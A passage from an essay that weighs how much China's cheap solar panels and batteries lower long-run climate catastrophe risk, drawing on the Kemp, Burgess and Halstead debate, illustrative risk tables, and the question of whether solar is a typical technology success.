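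Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that scientists already study extreme scenarios too much. The implausible RCP8.5 and its successor account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues' figure of 2 billion people comes from a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues consider 2.1 to 3.5°C a more plausible range for a high-end scenario. They cite estimates that such warming would cost about 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100, while average income would still more than double in most countries.

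They also argue that predictions of disaster can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisation and abortion programmes. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support research on catastrophe but worry that it could make people feel hopeless and do nothing. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argue that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

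Some of the evidence in *Climate Endgame* is weak. The paper gives an 18 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, close to the one-in-six chance that Ord derives from the IPCC's older range. The newer assessment gives only about a 5 per cent chance of values above 5°C. The cloud simulations depend on carbon dioxide reaching about 1,200 parts per million, and Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible path to that level.

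The argument about food is harder to settle. Forum commenters discussed a 2021 report that put the chance of the four largest maize producers all losing more than 10 per cent of their crop in the same year at near zero today, but at 6 per cent a year in the 2040s. Over that decade, the chance of at least one such failure would be almost 50 per cent. Halstead replied that irrigation and other adaptation could limit the damage, and that food prices might end up around 25 per cent higher than without climate change. The world has survived losses of more than 10 per cent before but has hardly any experience of losses above 20 per cent.

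Predictions of rising average incomes do not resolve the concern about cascading failures either, because the models behind them mostly leave such failures out. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, accepts that the narrower range for climate sensitivity makes catastrophe less likely, but says scientists have not ruled out some of the extreme possibilities.

A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that between 2014 and 2022 the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expected serious effects, in some cases by about a degree. The reader still expected the good news on temperature to outweigh this. Ord accepted that "mixed" might be a better summary of the climate news.

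The dissent gives a better reason to doubt the precision of Halstead's estimate than to believe that the risk is high. His 19 reviewers included Burgess and one of the researchers behind *Climate Endgame*, so he had informed criticism. But even a small chance that his model is badly wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. Someone who gives 99 per cent weight to a model that puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, and 1 per cent to a model that puts it at 1 in 100, should put the overall risk at about 11 in 100,000.

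The dissent has opposing implications for the value of China's contribution. Each tenth of a degree avoided is worth more if civilisation is fragile, but cutting emissions prevents a smaller share of the danger if natural feedbacks drive much of the warming.

### From cheaper panels to a safer future

To credit China with lowering long-run risk, analysts must estimate four things: how much solar and battery production depended on its investment, how much sooner equipment became cheap as a result, how much this reduced the chance of severe warming, and how likely such warming is to ruin the long-run future. The inputs below are illustrative, and the results could be too high or too low.

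| Step | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output that nobody else would have supplied | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Years by which cheap equipment came sooner | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Warming avoided for each of those years | 0.006°C | 0.02°C | 3.3 |
| Resulting cut in the chance of more than 4°C | 0.13 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points | 18 |
| Chance that such warming ruins the future | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 100 |
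| Cut in long-run risk | about 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1,800 |

The figures in years are rounded from the earlier calculation of lost production. The low case for warming counts only the emissions that solar panels and batteries can prevent. The high case assumes that expensive clean energy would have delayed every kind of emissions cut, because governments would have been less willing to act. The change in the chance of 4°C of warming comes from the simple model in the previous section, with median warming of 2.9°C.

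The chance that 4°C of warming would ruin the future can be estimated from Halstead's figures. If the total existential risk from climate change is 1 in 100,000, and all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance of reaching 4°C, then the chance of ruin at 4°C is 1 in 5,000. It rises to 1 in 50 if the total risk is 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate and the level Halstead struggles to exceed.

This last judgement is the largest source of uncertainty because it changes the answer by a factor of 100, compared with 18 for everything before it. Better research on Chinese subsidies would therefore narrow the range only modestly. The simple average of the two cases is about 1 in 4,000, almost all of it from the high case, so even a moderate chance that the high case is right would matter a great deal.

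The 4°C threshold is also a choice. If only warming above 6°C could ruin the future, lowering median warming from 3.0 to 2.9°C would cut the chance of exceeding 6°C by about two-fifths in the same model, but only from 0.11 to 0.07 per cent. The model is least reliable at such extremes. Someone persuaded by Kemp and colleagues might instead assume that the risk of ruin rises by 1 in 1,000 for each degree of warming. The high case, which avoids 0.1°C, would then reduce long-run risk by 1 in 10,000, and the low case by about 1 in 170,000.

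If ruin means the death of all 8 billion people now alive, the low case is equivalent to saving about 2,000 lives and the high case to saving about 4 million. Air pollution from fossil fuels already kills millions of people, so the ordinary health benefits of clean energy could easily be larger. Longtermists weigh the two differently because they also count everyone who might live in the future.

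### Is solar a typical success?

Ackva and Halstead conclude from the example of solar power that early support for a technology can cut emissions far beyond the country that pays for it. *Good news on climate change* estimates that more than 85 per cent of future emissions will come from outside the West. A cheaper technology can reduce those emissions without an international agreement, because people buy it for their own benefit. Founders Pledge's climate work therefore favours groups that promote neglected low-carbon technologies.

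A subsidy can look much more cost-effective once its effects abroad are counted. Halstead reports that Germany's solar incentives cost more than $500 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, which is a very high price for cutting German emissions. But if cheaper panels avoided another six tonnes elsewhere for each tonne avoided in Germany, the cost would fall to about $71 a tonne. Gerarden found that 86 per cent of the extra solar capacity from German-induced innovation was abroad, which makes a ratio of that size plausible.

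In the comments on the essay, Ackva went further, arguing that almost all the causes of the improved emissions outlook were policies to support particular technologies, as opposed to carbon prices and national targets. This seems too strong, since slower economic growth and cheap gas also helped. He is more convincing when he says that Germany's subsidies would have been a strange choice for anyone trying to cut emissions quickly in the early 2000s. He thinks people supported the subsidies mainly because they liked solar power and disliked nuclear power.

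People also chose solar as an example after it had succeeded. Nuclear power once looked at least as promising. Halstead cites a calculation that the world could replace coal and gas power in less than ten years if it built reactors as fast per person as Sweden did in the 1970s and 1980s. But accidents led to public opposition and stricter rules, costs rose in Europe and the United States, and construction almost stopped in most countries outside China. Fusion has received public money for decades without producing a commercial power station. Even within solar, most thin-film start-ups failed.

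To see how much this selection can matter, suppose a fund spends $10 billion on each of ten technologies, and only one succeeds, avoiding 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The fund paid $2 a tonne if we count only the money spent on the success, but $20 a tonne if we include the nine failures, which may still be a bargain.

Solar panels had advantages that many technologies lack. It takes about 2.5 million 400-watt panels to provide a gigawatt, but only one large nuclear reactor. Solar manufacturers therefore had many more chances to improve their product, and a bad batch did not ruin them. They could also borrow methods from the semiconductor industry. Batteries had similar advantages, including early customers who would pay more for a better phone or laptop. Electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, may follow the same pattern, and Halstead reports that their costs are already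 falling as production grows. Equipment for capturing carbon from power stations is a weaker candidate, because it adds to the cost of electricity and few people would buy it without a subsidy or a rule requiring it.

German subsidies became such a good investment partly because Chinese cities and banks financed enormous factories, mostly to promote local growth. A donor who supports a new technology today cannot count on another country to finance factories on that scale. *Good news on climate change* also points out that governments and companies have spent trillions of dollars on climate change. Solar's success is therefore better evidence of what a very large effort can achieve than of what a small donation can.

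The lesson is most defensible as advice to support a range of technologies, especially those that factories can mass-produce and that people will eventually want to buy without help. *Good news on climate change* recommends variety, including nuclear and geothermal power, on the grounds that renewables are unlikely to solve the whole problem. A study Halstead cites found that wind and solar growth was accelerating in only 5 of 27 countries and stalling in 11.

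### Dependence and rivalry

Halstead cites forecasts that put the chance of a war between great powers before 2100 at about one in three. Such a war could end cooperation on climate change and lead countries to use whatever energy was cheapest. He thinks they would have little reason to return to fossil fuels if clean energy cost less, so cheap solar panels could help limit emissions even if cooperation ended.

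That insurance is less reliable when one country makes most of the equipment. In a war involving China, its opponents might struggle to get new panels and could return to coal when cooperation had also broken down.

China's dominance may also add to the rivalry through disputes over tariffs, export controls and lost factories. If it raised the chance of a great-power war by 0.1 percentage points, and one such war in 100 would ruin humanity's future, the added risk would be 1 in 100,000. That is nearly 40 times the benefit in the low case above, but about a fiftieth of the benefit in the high case. Solar power and electric cars could also reduce the risk of war by making countries less dependent on imported oil and gas. Halstead doubts that climate change will be an important cause of conflict between the United States and China, and thinks people who want to prevent a war between them should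 work directly on relations between the two countries.
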